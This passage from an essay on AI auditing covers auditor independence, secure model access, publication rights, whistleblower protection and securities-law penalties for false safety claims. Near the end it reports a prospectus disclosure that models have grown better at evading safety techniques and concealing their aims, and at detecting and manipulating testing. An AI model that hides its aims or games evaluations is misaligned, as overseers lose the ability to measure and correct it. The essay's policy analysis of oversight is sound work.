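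Brundage and colleagues would require payment from someone other than the company only for audits at the high level and above. For moderate audits, they would rely on measures such as waiting periods before auditors take jobs in the industry. But auditors in Gujarat misreported simple measurements that anyone could repeat, which suggests that Brundage and colleagues should consider independent payment at lower levels too.

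Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and could gain business from rules favouring accredited firms. After Enron, Congress created a board that inspects accounting firms, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

### Security, secrets and false comfort

Companies worry that every auditor with access to a model's weights is one more person a spy could bribe or hack. One way to reduce this risk is for the auditor to send a program that examines the model on the company's computers and returns the results, without letting her copy the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure software of this general kind, but only on small systems that weren't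 in commercial use. The worry therefore remains serious for the largest models, though it hardly applies to interviews or most test records.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because companies already show confidential files to accountants and possible buyers under strict agreements. An auditor might also work for a competitor, but a company can keep its most sensitive files on its own premises and show them to only some of the auditors. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to assume the worst and report accordingly, as financial auditors can.

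California's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. For a developer of that size, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. It would take a much larger share of a small company's revenue, which is a reason to match the level of auditing to the danger.

The objection that worries me-too critics and auditors alike is false comfort.

A developer could advertise its system as "independently audited" after a limited three-week audit, and few customers would ask what the auditors hadn't seen. Boeing's 737 MAX was officially certified, although American regulators had left much of the checking to Boeing's own staff. Two crashes killed 346 people. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to include the audit's level, scope and assumptions, and want the findings cancelled when the system changes. That would help careful readers, but many people still believe that a financial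 audit guarantees there is no fraud, although accountants have never promised this.

### Who may publish the findings

An auditor can't reassure the public if only the company's board reads her report. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact secrets and legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

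Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". He also expects evaluators who are given a desk at the company and invited to Friday drinks to befriend the staff they should criticise. Some redaction seems unavoidable, since a full report could reveal how to steal a model. The evaluators could at least state whether the redacted passages affect their conclusions, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face break-in. Rotating evaluators every year or two would make friendship less of a problem.

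Researchers without a contract don't need the company's permission to publish, but they can lose access or face a lawsuit. In August 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts from volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. AI companies' terms often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, but safety researchers may need to try. In 2024 more than 300 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith.

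A criminal could pretend to be a researcher, so Brundage and colleagues propose protecting only people who follow accepted practices, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. A company that promises this protection can still change its terms, but legislators could make the protection more dependable.

### What employees know

If a developer publishes only its best test results, readers can't see the others, and an auditor may not see them either if the company leaves them out of the files it hands over. The employee who ran the tests does know about them. The public learned of Meta's research on teenagers and of the warnings to OpenAI's executives because employees had kept a record and someone passed it on.

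Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The study covers only frauds that became public, and healthcare differs in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

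Employees can be wrong, since they may see only part of a project or resent a manager, so documents are better evidence than memories. Those who speak out also risk their careers. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Many American whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of the law, so they offer little help to someone worried about a dangerous but legal practice. California's new protection for certain safety staff is broader but covers few people.

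A company that protects its whistleblowers also makes its statements more believable, because publishing a false claim is riskier when any of 200 employees could safely contradict it.

### When lying is expensive

If a false safety claim would earn a developer $20 million and has a 5% chance of being exposed, the penalty must exceed $400 million for the lie to lose money on average, because 5% of $400 million is $20 million. If employees can speak safely and the chance rises to 40%, a penalty above $50 million is enough. An honest company can make the same claim cheaply because it expects to pay no penalty.

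American consumer law forbids claims likely to mislead customers about something important, even if the company didn't mean to deceive them. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when the tool had scored 53% in a test on general text. Workado settled. Anyone with access to the product could have checked that claim, but a statement like "we take safety seriously" is too vague for a court to call false. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking a later order or settlement.

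Securities law is stricter. A company that offers shares to the American public must file a prospectus that describes the main risks. If the prospectus contains a false statement about something important to investors, or omits a fact the law requires, people who bought the shares can sue without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the executives who signed the filing can be personally liable unless they investigated properly. Investors who sue over a blog post, however, generally have to prove that the company knew the post was misleading or was reckless. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that silence alone isn't enough for such a claim.

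The law also affects blog posts. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, it wrote only a few cautious sentences and named the securities rule it was following. The prospectus became public in October and has 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

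A long list of risks proves little. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a great many. Listing a risk protects the company, because investors can't easily complain later about a danger it warned them about. The list is useful where the company reports something that has already happened.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it calls voluntary, Anthropic writes that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". In the prospectus, the company goes beyond this possibility and reports that its models have already become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims. It adds that its ability to measure whether the models behave as intended "may decline as a result", as Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*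 (2026).

Companies can get into trouble for telling investors that a problem might happen when they know it already has. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when it knew the data had already been misused.

Employees who speak publicly about AI's dangers make the wording of a company's prospectus even riskier. The State of AI described this problem at Anthropic, where Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research, had talked openly about the dangers. Opponents could quote an equally blunt prospectus in court, but his public statements would contradict a milder one.

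Securities law protects investors, so a company has to disclose only what matters to them. If a large bank wrongly refused 500 customers, it could probably leave that out of its prospectus.
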